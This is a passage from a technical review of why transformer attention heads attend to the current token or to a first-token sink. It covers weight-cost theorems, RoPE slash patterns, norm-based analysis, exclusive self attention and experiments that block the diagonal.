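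Most of a model's heads can be "sink or diagonal" even if very few are diagonal. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, at least 94% of heads are sink heads and 0.6% are diagonal. The trend with depth may also be specific to Gemma. Layer 2 of Mistral puts an unusually large share of its attention on sinks, whereas layer 2 of Gemma-3-4B is the study's example of a layer with uniform heads.

The flat profile that Reese and colleagues found in their Llama 2 model is weak evidence too, because the first row of the matrix supplies more than half of their average and is the same in every layer. A few self-routing heads in one part of the network would also hardly change an average over all heads in a layer. If one of the 32 heads in a layer went from putting 2% of its attention on the diagonal to putting 80% there, the layer's average would rise by about 2.4 percentage points.

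Strong attention to the current token can occur even in the first layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), a study of how early layers join word pieces into words, examined attention from position 500 in ordinary web text. One first-layer head attended predominantly to its own position, while another attended more to the nearest tokens. The study splits attention scores into parts that depend on the tokens and on their positions. For the head that attended mainly to its own position, the score from comparing tokens ranges from about −50 to 100 and is high for identical tokens. The positional score varies much less, from about −40 to 0.

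This head seems to attend from each token to itself because the tokens match, not because the offset is zero. If so, it should also attend to other occurrences of the same word, and would count as a self-routing head on text without repetition but partly as a duplicate-token head on text with many repeated words. One head does not show how common this is, but it gives a reason to expect some self-routing heads in the first layer, where context has not yet made the vectors for two occurrences of a word differ.

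### Earlier results from encoders

Older studies looked mostly at encoders, transformers that read a whole text or recording at once. Their results on depth point in opposite directions.

*From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, the 2019 study of translation models, examined encoders with 6 layers of 16 heads each, inspecting the attention maps of all 96 heads by eye on ten sentences per language pair. It found diagonal heads especially in the first layer. In some of these, most tokens attended to themselves while a few attended elsewhere, perhaps because the head served a function that only those few tokens needed. A far more common pattern, found in about two thirds of the heads, was for runs of neighbouring tokens to all attend to the same token, often in a way that matched a phrase of the sentence.

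In speech recognition, Zhang and colleagues found that attention was most concentrated near the diagonal at the top of the network. The table gives their diagonality scores for an encoder with 12 layers and four heads per layer, measured on passages read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Layer | Average | Lowest head | Highest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.533 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.687 | 0.618 | 0.841 |
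| 3 | 0.616 | 0.606 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.625 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 0.821 | 0.631 | 0.987 |
| 7 | 0.843 | 0.705 | 0.970 |
| 8 | 0.843 | 0.721 | 0.953 |
| 9 | 0.805 | 0.657 | 0.911 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.938 |
| 11 | 0.832 | 0.710 | 0.885 |
| 12 | 0.925 | 0.906 | 0.951 |

The average score in the first layer is barely above the 0.56 of a uniform head. The average jumps at layer 6, dips slightly at layers 9 and 10, and peaks in the last layer. These averages hide differences between heads in the same layer. Layer 6 contains the highest-scoring head in the model, but another of its heads scores only 0.631.

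Diagonality also increases with attention to nearby positions, so even a score of 0.925 does not establish that the last layer is self-routing. On a recording with 500 positions, a head could reach that score by giving 83% of its attention to its own position and spreading the rest evenly. It could also reach it with no attention to its own position, if the positions it attends to are about 28 steps away on average.

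A training experiment gives better evidence that the top layers hardly need to move information between positions. Zhang and colleagues trained new encoders in which the upper layers had feed-forward blocks but no attention. With 12 attention layers, the model got 3.5% of characters wrong on one of the test sets. The error rate was 3.4% without attention in the top layer, 3.6% without it in the top two, 3.8% without it in the top three and 4.2% without it in the top six. The useful attention thus extends up to about layer 10, where the diagonality scores also dip.

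The third result comes from *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, which averaged each head's attention matrices over many texts to get one constant matrix per head. About 90% of these matrices had a diagonal pattern. The model was the base version of RoBERTa, an encoder trained to fill in hidden words. It has 144 heads, so about 130 showed the pattern. Averaging favours the diagonal because attention to the current word or its neighbours stays on or near the diagonal in every text, whereas a head that picks out verbs attends to different positions in each text, so its average is spread out.

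The same study tests how much of the pattern is attention to the current token. The researchers replaced all the model's attention matrices with fixed ones, left its weights unchanged, and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors. The table shows the results for two tasks, finding names in a text and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Higher scores are better.

| Attention matrices | Finding names | Grammaticality |
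|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Average over many texts | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Weight falls with distance from the current token | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| All zeros | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Identity (each token attends only to itself) | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Replacing the attention in every head with the identity matrix does no better than removing attention altogether. If most of the 130 heads attended mainly to the current token, the identity matrix should be a good substitute for them. For finding names, a matrix that includes neighbouring words recovers much of the loss, which suggests that the diagonal pattern mattered mainly because it included the neighbours. This is not a clean test of the 90% figure, because the replacement also affects heads without a diagonal pattern.

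None of these encoder figures transfers directly to a language model with a causal mask. At 256 tokens, a uniform head has a diagonal attention mass of 0.4% in an encoder and 2.4% under a causal mask. A token in an encoder also has neighbours on both sides, so a head that attends around the diagonal can spread its weight over more positions.

The sinks also differ. About 40% of the heads in RoBERTa put most of their attention on special markers at the start and end of the text. Under a causal mask, tokens cannot attend to an end marker that comes after them.

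The later layers of the two kinds of model are also trained for different tasks. A causal model has to turn the vector at each position into a prediction of the next token. A speech encoder has to identify the sound at that position, so it makes sense for attention in its last layers to concentrate there once the earlier layers have gathered the context. A rise in diagonality near the top of a speech encoder is therefore weak evidence that self-routing heads in a language model are also near the top.

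## Why a head attends to the current token or to the first token

Sink heads appear to far outnumber self-routing heads in the models with published counts. One proposed reason is that a head usually needs larger query and key weights to make each token attend to itself than to make every token attend to the first.

### How the weights produce a diagonal

In the score s_ij, the query and key matrices merge into one, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. With d for the length of the query and key vectors,

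s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

A token's score for itself is s_ii = x_iᵀ W_QK x_i / √d. Any square matrix W is the sum of a symmetric part, (W + Wᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, (W − Wᵀ)/2. Swapping the rows and columns of a skew-symmetric matrix K flips its sign, so the number xᵀKx equals its own negative and must be zero, so only the symmetric part of W_QK contributes to the self-score.

The skew-symmetric part can still affect whether a token attends to itself, because it changes the competing scores. Suppose W_QK has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), token a has the vector (1, 0), and token b has the vector (0, 1). If we leave out the division by √d, each token's score for itself is 1, a's score for b is 2, and b's score for a is 0. So a mostly attends to b when it comes after b, and b mostly attends to itself when it comes after a.

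For a reliable diagonal, both tokens must prefer themselves by some margin κ, whichever comes first. That requires s_aa − s_ab ≥ κ and s_bb − s_ba ≥ κ. Adding the two conditions gives

(x_a − x_b)ᵀ W_QK (x_a − x_b) / √d ≥ 2κ

The skew-symmetric part drops out again, and the rest depends only on the difference between the two vectors. Similar tokens are therefore harder to keep apart. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the head has to amplify their difference ten times as strongly as it would for perpendicular vectors.

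*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) uses "routing" in a different sense. It splits a head's table of scores, before the softmax, into the same two parts, but uses "routing" only for the skew-symmetric part, which measures how much more one token attends to another than the reverse. It calls the symmetric part "filtering". The routing entry for positions i and j is (s_ij − s_ji)/2, which is always zero on the diagonal, so a token cannot route to itself in this sense.

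Jamil and Kapadia split 1,776 heads in five models into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts and found that the symmetric part is usually larger. The skew-symmetric part is larger in only 48 of the 720 heads of GPT-2 Large and 17 of the 384 heads of Pythia-410M. A head with a larger symmetric part isn't necessarily diagonal, because high scores in both directions between two different tokens also add to the symmetric part.

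They also trained a model with 125 million parameters in which every self-score is negative and all other scores come from a skew-symmetric matrix. A token in this model can attend mostly to itself only if its scores for the other tokens are even lower. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 31.1, compared with 27.9 for a standard model. The design also removes mutual matching between different tokens, so the negative self-scores may not be the only cause of the higher perplexity.

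### Diagonals that depend on position

Most recent open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a query by a key, the rotations affect the result only through the distance i − j. At distance zero they cancel, so the self-score is the same as it would be without RoPE, and the argument about the symmetric part holds exactly.

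At other distances the rotation changes the score, so a head can attend to the current token because of its position rather than its content. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. A slash pattern is a concentration of attention on one diagonal. For each offset k, the researchers averaged D_k over 500 texts of 6,000 tokens, leaving out the first four positions.

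They selected heads with average attention of at least 10%, which at offset zero is about 65 times the uniform baseline for that length. These heads have offsets from 0 to 4. Their example for offset zero is head 7 in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, counting both from 0.

In these heads the queries, the keys or both are nearly the same for every token before the rotation. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, this is because all token vectors share a large common component, which the head's weights pick out. In Qwen, a large constant added to the queries and keys has the same effect. If queries and keys are both constant, the score depends only on distance:

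s(i − j) = sum over l of A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Each l stands for one pair of numbers, which RoPE rotates at speed θ_l. A_l and φ_l depend on the query and the key. If every φ_l is zero, all the cosines peak at distance zero and the head has a diagonal pattern. Setting each φ_l to −θ_l moves the peak to distance one and gives a previous-token head.

A single speed is not enough to single out the current token, because a cosine repeats. With two pairs of equal size and speeds of 1 and 0.1, the score is 2.00 at distance zero, 1.54 at distance one and 0.56 at distance two. At distance six it rises back to 1.79, since the faster cosine has nearly completed a turn. Real heads have many more speeds, which suppress such repeats. When Cheng and colleagues left some pairs unrotated, the slash patterns weakened most if those pairs were fast and least if they were slow.

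The patterns also persisted on texts made of random tokens, where most of the heads kept more than half of their average attention on the slash. These heads evidently don't depend on meaningful text. The first-layer head from the detokenization study, by contrast, seems to depend on matching tokens.

Cheng and colleagues include offset zero in their experiments but not in their theorem. They prove that training produces a slash at offset one in a small two-layer transformer, on a task where each answer comes directly after its question. They argue that the proof would extend to larger offsets if the answers came later. At offset zero, attention would bring to the answer's position only information already there, so this argument gives no reason why training would produce a diagonal.

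### Why tokens should sometimes not mix

When many tokens average over nearly the same text, their vectors become more alike, and after many layers they may be hard to tell apart. Researchers call this oversmoothing. Súkeník and colleagues measure it as the average cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors.

Consider two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a head whose W_OV is the identity. If both tokens attend only to themselves, the vectors become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their similarity stays at zero. If the second token instead splits its attention equally between the two tokens, its vector becomes (0.5, 1.5) and the similarity rises to 0.32.

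More mixing does not always raise the similarity. If W_OV is −0.5 times the identity, diagonal attention again leaves the similarity at zero, but equal attention lowers it to −0.32. Súkeník and colleagues prove a general version by moving gradually from a fully diagonal attention matrix to a uniform one. Similarity rises with mixing if W_OV, on average, preserves the direction of the differences between tokens. It falls if W_OV reverses those differences and the reversal outweighs the variation that the head's own output adds. The theorem does not determine the direction of change for cases between these two.

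In measurements on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B, applying W_OV to each token separately, as a fully diagonal head would, lowered the average similarity. The heads' actual attention then raised it by slightly more than that, and uniform attention raised it much more. About half of the heads met the condition under which mixing always increases similarity, and few met the opposite condition.

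These measurements support the idea that diagonal attention counteracts oversmoothing, at least within one attention step. They do not show how similarity builds up across a whole network, where feed-forward blocks also change the vectors. They also do not explain why sinks are so common, because a sink prevents mixing too.

### Hard and soft switches

Súkeník and colleagues contrast their soft attention switch, which lets a token's own value through, with a hard switch, which makes the head's output for that token zero. An attention sink on the first token gives a hard switch if the first token's value is zero.

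Súkeník and colleagues consider a head that should write nothing for some tokens, which they call dormant, and copy an earlier token for the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, two ways of producing a zero output without a sink are impossible. A dormant token cannot attend to itself while W_OV maps its vector to zero, and it cannot attend to several earlier tokens whose values cancel out.

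In the proof, the head may need to copy any ordinary token later, and it couldn't do so if W_OV mapped that token's vector to zero. This rules out the first option if the head's outputs span as many dimensions as its inputs. The second option fails if the vectors in each text are linearly independent, or if they all lie on the same side of a plane through the origin. Attention shares are never negative, so an average of such vectors can't be zero. That leaves the first token, whose value the proof assumes to be zero.

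According to Súkeník and colleagues, the geometric conditions hold in pretrained models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, no other token's vector has a positive cosine similarity with the first token's, so the other tokens' vectors all lie on one side. The condition on the outputs is harder to apply to real models, because the proof uses a single head as wide as the residual stream. A real head is much narrower, so W_OV must map many directions to zero. A token whose vector lies mostly in those directions could attend to itself and still write almost nothing.

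Many trained heads resemble the ones in the proof. In 16% of the heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 21% in Gemma 7B, the first and previous tokens together receive at least 60% of the attention, and each receives at least 10%. This pattern is consistent with a head that copies the previous token when needed and otherwise attends to the first token as a sink.

### The cost of a sink and of a diagonal

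A head that only has to stop communication between tokens can use either a sink on the first token or a diagonal. It can form a sink whenever the first token's vector points away from all the others, as it does in those middle layers. It can nearly always form a diagonal, because when all vectors have the same length, setting W_QK to a positive multiple of the identity gives every token its highest score for itself, unless another token has the same vector.

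The patterns need weights of different sizes. Training usually penalizes large weights, and the smallest penalty for any W_Q and W_K that produce a given W_QK is proportional to the nuclear norm of W_QK, which is the sum of its singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its main directions).

Súkeník and colleagues compare the sum of W_QK's singular values for a head that attends to the first token (a sink) and one that attends to the current token (a diagonal). They consider a first token and T others, all with perpendicular vectors of length 1. For the sink, W_QK has κ in every entry of its first column and zeros elsewhere, so every token gives the first one a score of κ. Its only nonzero singular value is κ√(T + 1). For the diagonal, W_QK is κ times the identity, which has T + 1 singular values of κ, so their sum is κ(T + 1).

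With T = 1,023, the sink requires 32κ and the diagonal 1,024κ. In both cases, κ must be about 11.5 for the last token to put 99% of its attention on its target (leaving out the division by √d). The diagonal therefore requires 32 times as much as the sink, compared with only twice as much for four tokens. The diagonal needs a separate direction for every token, while the sink needs only one, to recognize the first token.

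No real head contains this diagonal matrix, because a space of 64 or 128 dimensions can't contain 1,024 perpendicular directions. The example also leaves out what happens after attention. Diagonal attention changes the token's vector, and that change may be useful, harmful or irrelevant. If it is harmful, the sink is better, whatever weights it needs. If it is useful, a model with a sink has to make the same change in its feed-forward block, which also needs weights.

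### Two theorems on useful updates

Súkeník and colleagues compare the total weight cost of a diagonal and a sink when the update is useful, for a block made of one head and a feed-forward network. In the task of their Theorem 7.1, the block must double the vector of every dormant token and add the preceding token's vector to every copying token. With a diagonal, dormant tokens attend to themselves and the head doubles their vectors, whereas with a sink they attend to the first token and the feed-forward network does the doubling.

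The theorem assumes perpendicular token vectors and adds a separate vector for each position. The position vectors must be well spread out, and one linear map must be able to pick out the previous position. Attention is hard, meaning each token attends to exactly one position, whose score must exceed the others by a margin κ. The theorem gives an upper limit on the cost of a sink and a lower limit on the cost of any diagonal. When the sink's upper limit is below the diagonal's lower limit, the sink has the lower cost.

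Repeated tokens make it difficult for a head to use the diagonal. If the same dormant token appears twice in a row, the second must attend to itself, although both have the same content. If a copying token appears twice in a row, the second must attend to the first. The head can distinguish the two occurrences only by position, which it must use in opposite ways for the two kinds of token. With added position vectors, a dormant token's score must therefore get an extra boost at each later position. These boosts add up over the text, so the required weights grow with its length.

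For suitable position vectors, the cost of the best sink grows no faster than the logarithm of the text length, while the cost of the best diagonal grows in proportion to the length. Súkeník and colleagues also trained single blocks on the task, with five tokens of each kind. For texts of more than 100 tokens, the cost grew roughly as length to the power of 0.09 with a sink and 0.94 with a diagonal, so doubling the length raised it by about 6% and 92%. Below 100 tokens, where the number of dimensions for position grew with the length, the exponents were 0.85 with a sink and 1.87 with a diagonal.

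This result applies to heads that mix self-attention with copying. A head in which every token attends to itself could match each position vector with itself, so it would not need the growing boost.

Theorem 7.2 covers a broader task in which tokens form groups, such as the pieces of one word. The vectors of the dormant tokens in a group share a main direction and differ only in a small individual part, whose length is a fraction δ of the whole vector. Each copying token must receive the average of the earlier dormant tokens in its group, and each dormant token must again be roughly doubled. The theorem requires that the main directions of different groups be nearly perpendicular, that δ be at most 0.5, and that copying tokens select by group alone.

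A diagonal is expensive here because each dormant token has to prefer itself to others that are almost identical. As with the self-score, what counts is the squared difference between tokens, so the cost grows as 1/δ². It also grows with r_eff, the effective number of dimensions in which tokens of the same group differ. The sink is cheaper if

12κC/√d + 5(r + C) < κ r_eff / (δ²√d)

where C is the number of groups, r is the number of dimensions that the individual parts span, and d is now the width of the residual stream.

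For example, with three groups, κ = 10, d = 100 and r = r_eff = 10, the left side is 101. If the individual part is 20% of the vector's length, the right side is 250 and the sink is certain to have the lower cost. If it is 50%, the right side is 40 and the theorem does not determine which cost is lower. In blocks trained on this kind of task, the cost of the diagonal rose with r_eff/δ², while the cost of the sink did not depend on it.

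### When a diagonal may be cheaper

The bounds suggest that a diagonal is most likely when its update is useful, the tokens are easy to tell apart, and the text is short. A wider residual stream also favors the diagonal, because in these formulas it lowers the cost of attention but not the cost of the feed-forward block. If no two dormant tokens of a group ever appear together, the upper limit on attention cost is almost the same for the diagonal as for the sink, and the upper limit on the cost of the remaining weights is lower for the diagonal.

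Súkeník and colleagues do not prove that the diagonal has a lower cost than a sink in such cases. A proof would need a better lower bound on the cost of a sink, because their current bound counts only the attention weights. They conjecture that the cost of the other weights also has a lower bound that grows with r + C.

A larger gap is that the theorems assume position vectors added to the token vectors, as in GPT-2, while Llama and Gemma use RoPE. Under RoPE, a query can favour a particular distance, so queries from dormant tokens could favour distance zero and those from copying tokens distance one. The growing boost in Theorem 7.1 would then seem unnecessary. The heads found by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that a diagonal doesn't need a separate direction for every token, since nearly constant queries and keys can produce a diagonal. Súkeník and colleagues sketch an extension of their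 theory to RoPE but leave a rigorous cost comparison to future work.

A real layer also has many heads, which can perform different functions and share one feed-forward block. Adding a diagonal to such a layer may therefore take more or fewer resources than adding one to a block with a single head. Training also doesn't necessarily find the solution that needs the fewest resources. The theory gives a plausible reason for sinks to be more common in general, but it can't predict how many self-routing heads a particular model will have.

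### Forcing a token to attend to itself

The first token of a text attends only to itself. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether this helps make it a sink. They took 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens, left out the usual start marker, and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every head and layer. They did not restrict the later tokens' attention.

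The table shows the percentage of heads in which a position acts as a sink, meaning it receives on average more than 30% of the attention from itself and later tokens.

| Model | Position 1, before | Position 16, before | Position 16, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.1 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.2 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
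| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 |

In four of the five models, an ordinary token became a sink in about half the heads or more. The token's forced attention to itself adds only about two percentage points to its position's average, so most of the effect must come from later tokens attending to it. Position 1 remained a sink in nearly as many heads as before. Giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position had little effect in these four models, which suggests that its RoPE position is not the main cause.

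The effect was much weaker in Mistral, where the first token is a sink in 98% of heads with the start marker but rarely without it. When Kiya and colleagues moved the marker to position 16, that position became a sink in 64% of heads, so Mistral's sinks seem to depend more on the marker itself.

Kiya and colleagues propose that the cause is the lack of mixing between values, rather than the diagonal itself. To test this, they used texts that repeat a single token, so that all the values are the same and a head outputs that value wherever it attends. In Llama 3.2 3B, attention was spread over many positions, yet every position developed the extremely large activations that usually accompany sinks. When they inserted a different token near the start, the large activations remained at the positions before it and subsided after it. The effect was consistent in three of the five models, but in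 Mistral and Pythia it was weaker and depended on the tokens used.

A token that attends only to itself can become the sink for later tokens, so diagonal attention and attention sinks are not always alternatives. But the experiment forced self-attention in all heads at once. In a normal layer with one self-routing head, the other heads still bring in values from other tokens, so a few such heads need not turn ordinary tokens into sinks.

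## What attending to itself adds to a token's representation

A self-routing head moves almost nothing between positions, so its effect depends on what its OV circuit does to the token's own vector. The head's output at position i is the sum of two parts:

output = A_ii W_OV x_i + (sum over j ≠ i of A_ij W_OV x_j)

An attention head's output at token i is the sum of a self part, A_ii W_OV x_i, and a context part, which adds up A_ij W_OV x_j over the other tokens j. Diagonal attention mass averages A_ii and ignores W_OV, so two heads with the same score can change a token's representation in opposite ways.

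### One attention share, three updates

Suppose A_ii is 0.9 and the token's vector x is (1, 0). The table shows the self part for three OV circuits.

| W_OV | Self part | Residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times the identity | (0.45, 0) | (1.45, 0) |
| −0.5 times the identity | (−0.45, 0) | (0.55, 0) |
| A quarter turn, shrunk by half | (0, 0.45) | (1, 0.45) |

The first head adds 0.45x to the token's representation, which strengthens it, and the second subtracts 0.45x. The third leaves the original content unchanged and adds a transformed copy in a new direction. A trained W_OV usually mixes all three effects, and its eigenvalues roughly indicate the mixture.

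Strengthening or weakening a token's original direction matters only relative to what other components add to the vector. The next block normalizes the vector before using it, so (1.45, 0) and (0.55, 0) become the same input. If another head adds (0, 1), the two vectors become (1.45, 1) and (0.55, 1). After rescaling to length 1, their components in the token's original direction are 0.82 and 0.48.

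The size of the self part also depends on the other tokens, because the attention shares sum to 1. If W_OV is 0.5 times the identity, a token might receive 0.45x from itself when nothing else in the text matches its query, but only 0.05x when an earlier token takes 90% of the attention. The residual connection, which adds a block's output to its input, always keeps exactly one copy of x, regardless of the other tokens.

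### Weighting attention by the size of the vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the share A_ij with the length (norm) of the whole term, ‖A_ij W_OV x_j‖, to account for the lengths of the vectors. They call this norm-based analysis.

The measurements come from BERT-base, an encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, run on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the head where the length of the transformed vector W_OV x_j varied most, the longest was about 13 times as long as the shortest. The marker that separates two passages received a lot of attention, but the heads that attended to it most tended to give it short vectors, so it contributed little. Common words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, though their attention shares showed no such pattern. A head in which "the" attends to itself may therefore add less to that token's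 representation than its diagonal attention suggests.

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to the residual connection and the normalization that follows it in BERT. They added up the self parts of all heads in a layer, did the same for the context parts, and defined a mixing ratio:

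r_i = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖self part + x_i‖)

The full measure accounts for normalization, which rescales both terms. The token's own share of its updated vector is 1 − r_i. The table gives the average of this share as the measure includes more of the block.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention shares alone | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Attention shares and vector lengths | 14.8% | 15.6% |
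| The above and the residual connection | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| The above and normalization | 81.2% | 83.8% |

The first row is diagonal attention mass, averaged over the whole model. The token's own share is several times higher in the second row, probably because much of the attention to other positions goes to markers and punctuation, whose vectors are short. Vectors from different positions can also partly cancel when the heads add them.

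The largest change comes from adding the residual connection. In BERT-base, the self part is about 0.17 times as long as the context part (14.8 / 85.2, from the second row), while the self part and x_i together are about 3.5 times as long as the context part (77.7 / 22.3, from the third row). The self part is therefore only about 5% as long as the token's total contribution to its own update. This estimate is rough because it combines averages of ratios, but a token's attention to itself evidently adds little to what the residual connection already preserves in these models.

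Length is an imperfect measure of importance, though, because a vector's effect on the prediction also depends on whether later layers amplify its direction or don't use it at all. A short vector can therefore change the prediction more than a long one.

The 81% figure comes from encoders and is not an estimate for models such as Llama or Gemma. Kobayashi and colleagues examined 32 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, all trained to fill in hidden words. Most of the words such a model reads are visible and correct, so it mainly has to reproduce them, which the researchers suggest is why so much of each vector survives. Where a word was hidden, the context supplied 19–30% of the update in the middle and later layers, compared with 15–20% overall. A causal language model has to turn every token into a prediction of the next one, which makes each position a little more like a hidden word. Many newer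 models also normalize a vector before the heads read it instead of after the addition, which changes the relative size of the two terms.

The context's share of the update also varied with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large. One reason is that the OV circuits of the larger models tend to shrink their input vectors, while those of the smallest models enlarge them.

### The attention similarity bias

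Zhai studied the direction of a head's output in a causal model, rather than its length. He compared the output before multiplication by W_O with the token's own value vector, v_i = W_V x_i, and calls their similarity the attention similarity bias. Attention to the current token and similarity between different tokens' value vectors both contribute to it.

If a token with the value vector (1, 0) gives half its attention to itself and half to a token with the value vector (0.6, 0.8), the head's output is (0.8, 0.4). The first token contributes 0.5 of the 0.8 along its own value vector, and the other token contributes 0.3.

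Zhai considers the component along the token's own value unnecessary, because the residual connection already carries the token's content to the feed-forward block, which can transform it. He also considers the component harmful, because it leaves less room in the head's output for information from the context.

The first argument is right that W_OV x_i contains no information that x_i lacks, since it is computed from x_i alone. But if the head stops doing this computation, the feed-forward block has to take it over. A block that uses the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, needs two hidden units to pass on one number with its sign intact. Copying the linear map of a single 64-dimensional head would take 128 of the 3,072 hidden units in a layer of BERT-base, and copying all twelve heads would take up to half of them. Even then, the block would only reproduce a self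 part with a constant A_ii. Whether it is worth moving the computation out of the head depends on how useful the transformation was, which only an experiment can settle.

### Removing the token's own direction

Zhai's proposal, exclusive self attention (XSA), adds one operation to each head:

1. Compute the weighted sum of values as usual, y_i = A_i1 v_1 + … + A_ii v_i.
2. Find how much of it lies along the token's own value, c = (y_i · v_i) / ‖v_i‖².
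3. Subtract that component, z_i = y_i − c v_i.
4. Multiply z_i by W_O and add the result to the residual stream.

The extra step takes two lines of code and almost no computing time. It is a stronger intervention than blocking the diagonal, as the two-token example shows.

| Change to the head | Output before W_O |
|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Block the diagonal before the softmax | (0.6, 0.8) |
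| Delete the self part after the softmax | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Multiply the output by 1 − A_ii | (0.4, 0.2) |
| XSA | (0, 0.4) |

*Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which uses XSA in a diffusion model, makes the same point about the last two rows. Scaling by 1 − A_ii does not change the direction of the output, whereas XSA also removes the component of the other tokens' values that lies along the token's own value.

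With XSA, a duplicate-token head in the first layer of a RoPE model would write nothing about the earlier occurrence of a word, because both occurrences have the same value vector. A token that attends only to itself gets an output of exactly zero, as the first token of a text always does. In the terms of Súkeník and colleagues, XSA turns the diagonal from a soft switch into a hard one. Zhai describes XSA as an implicit attention sink, since a head can leave unwanted attention on the diagonal without adding anything to its output. A model trained with XSA could therefore have more diagonal attention than a standard model, even though that attention would add nothing to the output.

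Zhai trained causal models of three sizes with and without XSA, each on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb web text in 2,048-token sequences. The baselines were standard transformers with RoPE. He tuned the learning rate for the baselines and reused it for XSA, which if anything favours the baselines. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of language, knowledge and reasoning.

| Parameters | Standard | XSA | Gain | Gain without BoolQ |
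|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 53.22 | 53.48 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 1.3 billion | 56.16 | 57.19 | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 58.06 | 59.42 | 1.36 | 1.00 |

Zhai concludes that the gain grows with model size, but this trend depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. XSA lowered BoolQ accuracy by 3.2 points in the middle model and raised it by 3.9 in the largest. Without BoolQ, the middle model gains most, as the last column shows. The benefit itself looks better supported. XSA improved results on six of the eight tests in the smallest model and seven in each of the others, and it lowered training and validation loss at all three sizes. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the loss advantage held at four learning rates and grew as the training sequences lengthened from 512 to 16,384 tokens. It also persisted when Zhai added learned sink tokens to the models with and without XSA, so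 XSA does more than provide a place for unwanted attention.

These experiments show that a model can work without the component along a token's own value, and may perform better. They can't show how much of any benefit comes from removing the token's own contribution, because XSA also removes part of the context's contribution.

A test on a much smaller model suggests that full removal isn't best for every head. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students used XSA in a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. With full-strength XSA in three of the later layers, every run narrowly missed the target. The students then gave each head a learned gate between −1 and 1 that multiplies the subtracted component. A gate of 1 gives ordinary XSA, 0 gives a standard head, and a negative gate would strengthen the component.

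With gates in six layers and a schedule of 1,410 steps, the average loss over ten runs was 3.2787, compared with 3.2832 for the standard model on the same schedule. The difference is small, but about ten times its standard error. In a typical run of an earlier version, with gates in only three layers, all 18 gates ended above zero:

| Layer | Lowest gate | Highest gate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
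| 8 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Every head learned to remove some of the component. The gates started at zero and the training was short, so some might have risen further with more time. But the gates differed widely between heads trained for equally long, which suggests that some heads make better use of the component than others.

### Training without the diagonal

Blocking the diagonal before the softmax is a more direct test of a token's attention to itself, although it also redistributes the token's own share to other positions. In *SparseBERT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) came to this test by studying which entries of the attention matrix matter most. They trained BERT-base with a mask that learned a value between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions in each head. Neighbouring positions got the highest values and the diagonal got the lowest.

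They then retrained the model from scratch with the diagonal blocked in every layer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen entries, 128 out of 16,384. The table shows the scores on GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tasks), SWAG (common sense) and SQuAD 1.1 (questions about a passage).

| Model | GLUE, development set | GLUE, test set | SWAG | SQuAD 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
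| Standard | 83.8 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 87.1 |
| No diagonal | 83.9 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| 128 random entries blocked | 83.4 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 87.0 |

Blocking the diagonal did no harm on any of these measures. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, but the control makes the result more convincing, because blocking random entries did slightly more damage even though an average off-diagonal entry holds less attention than a diagonal one. Shi and colleagues explain that the residual connection can stand in for the diagonal, whereas a blocked link between two different tokens has no such substitute. They also compared eight sparser attention patterns with and without the diagonal, and the changes in average GLUE score ranged from −0.3 to +0.7 points.

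They support this with a proof that transformers without diagonal attention can still approximate any continuous function from one sequence of vectors to another, if the sequence has more than two tokens. The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not whether it needs more layers than one with diagonal attention or whether training would find it.

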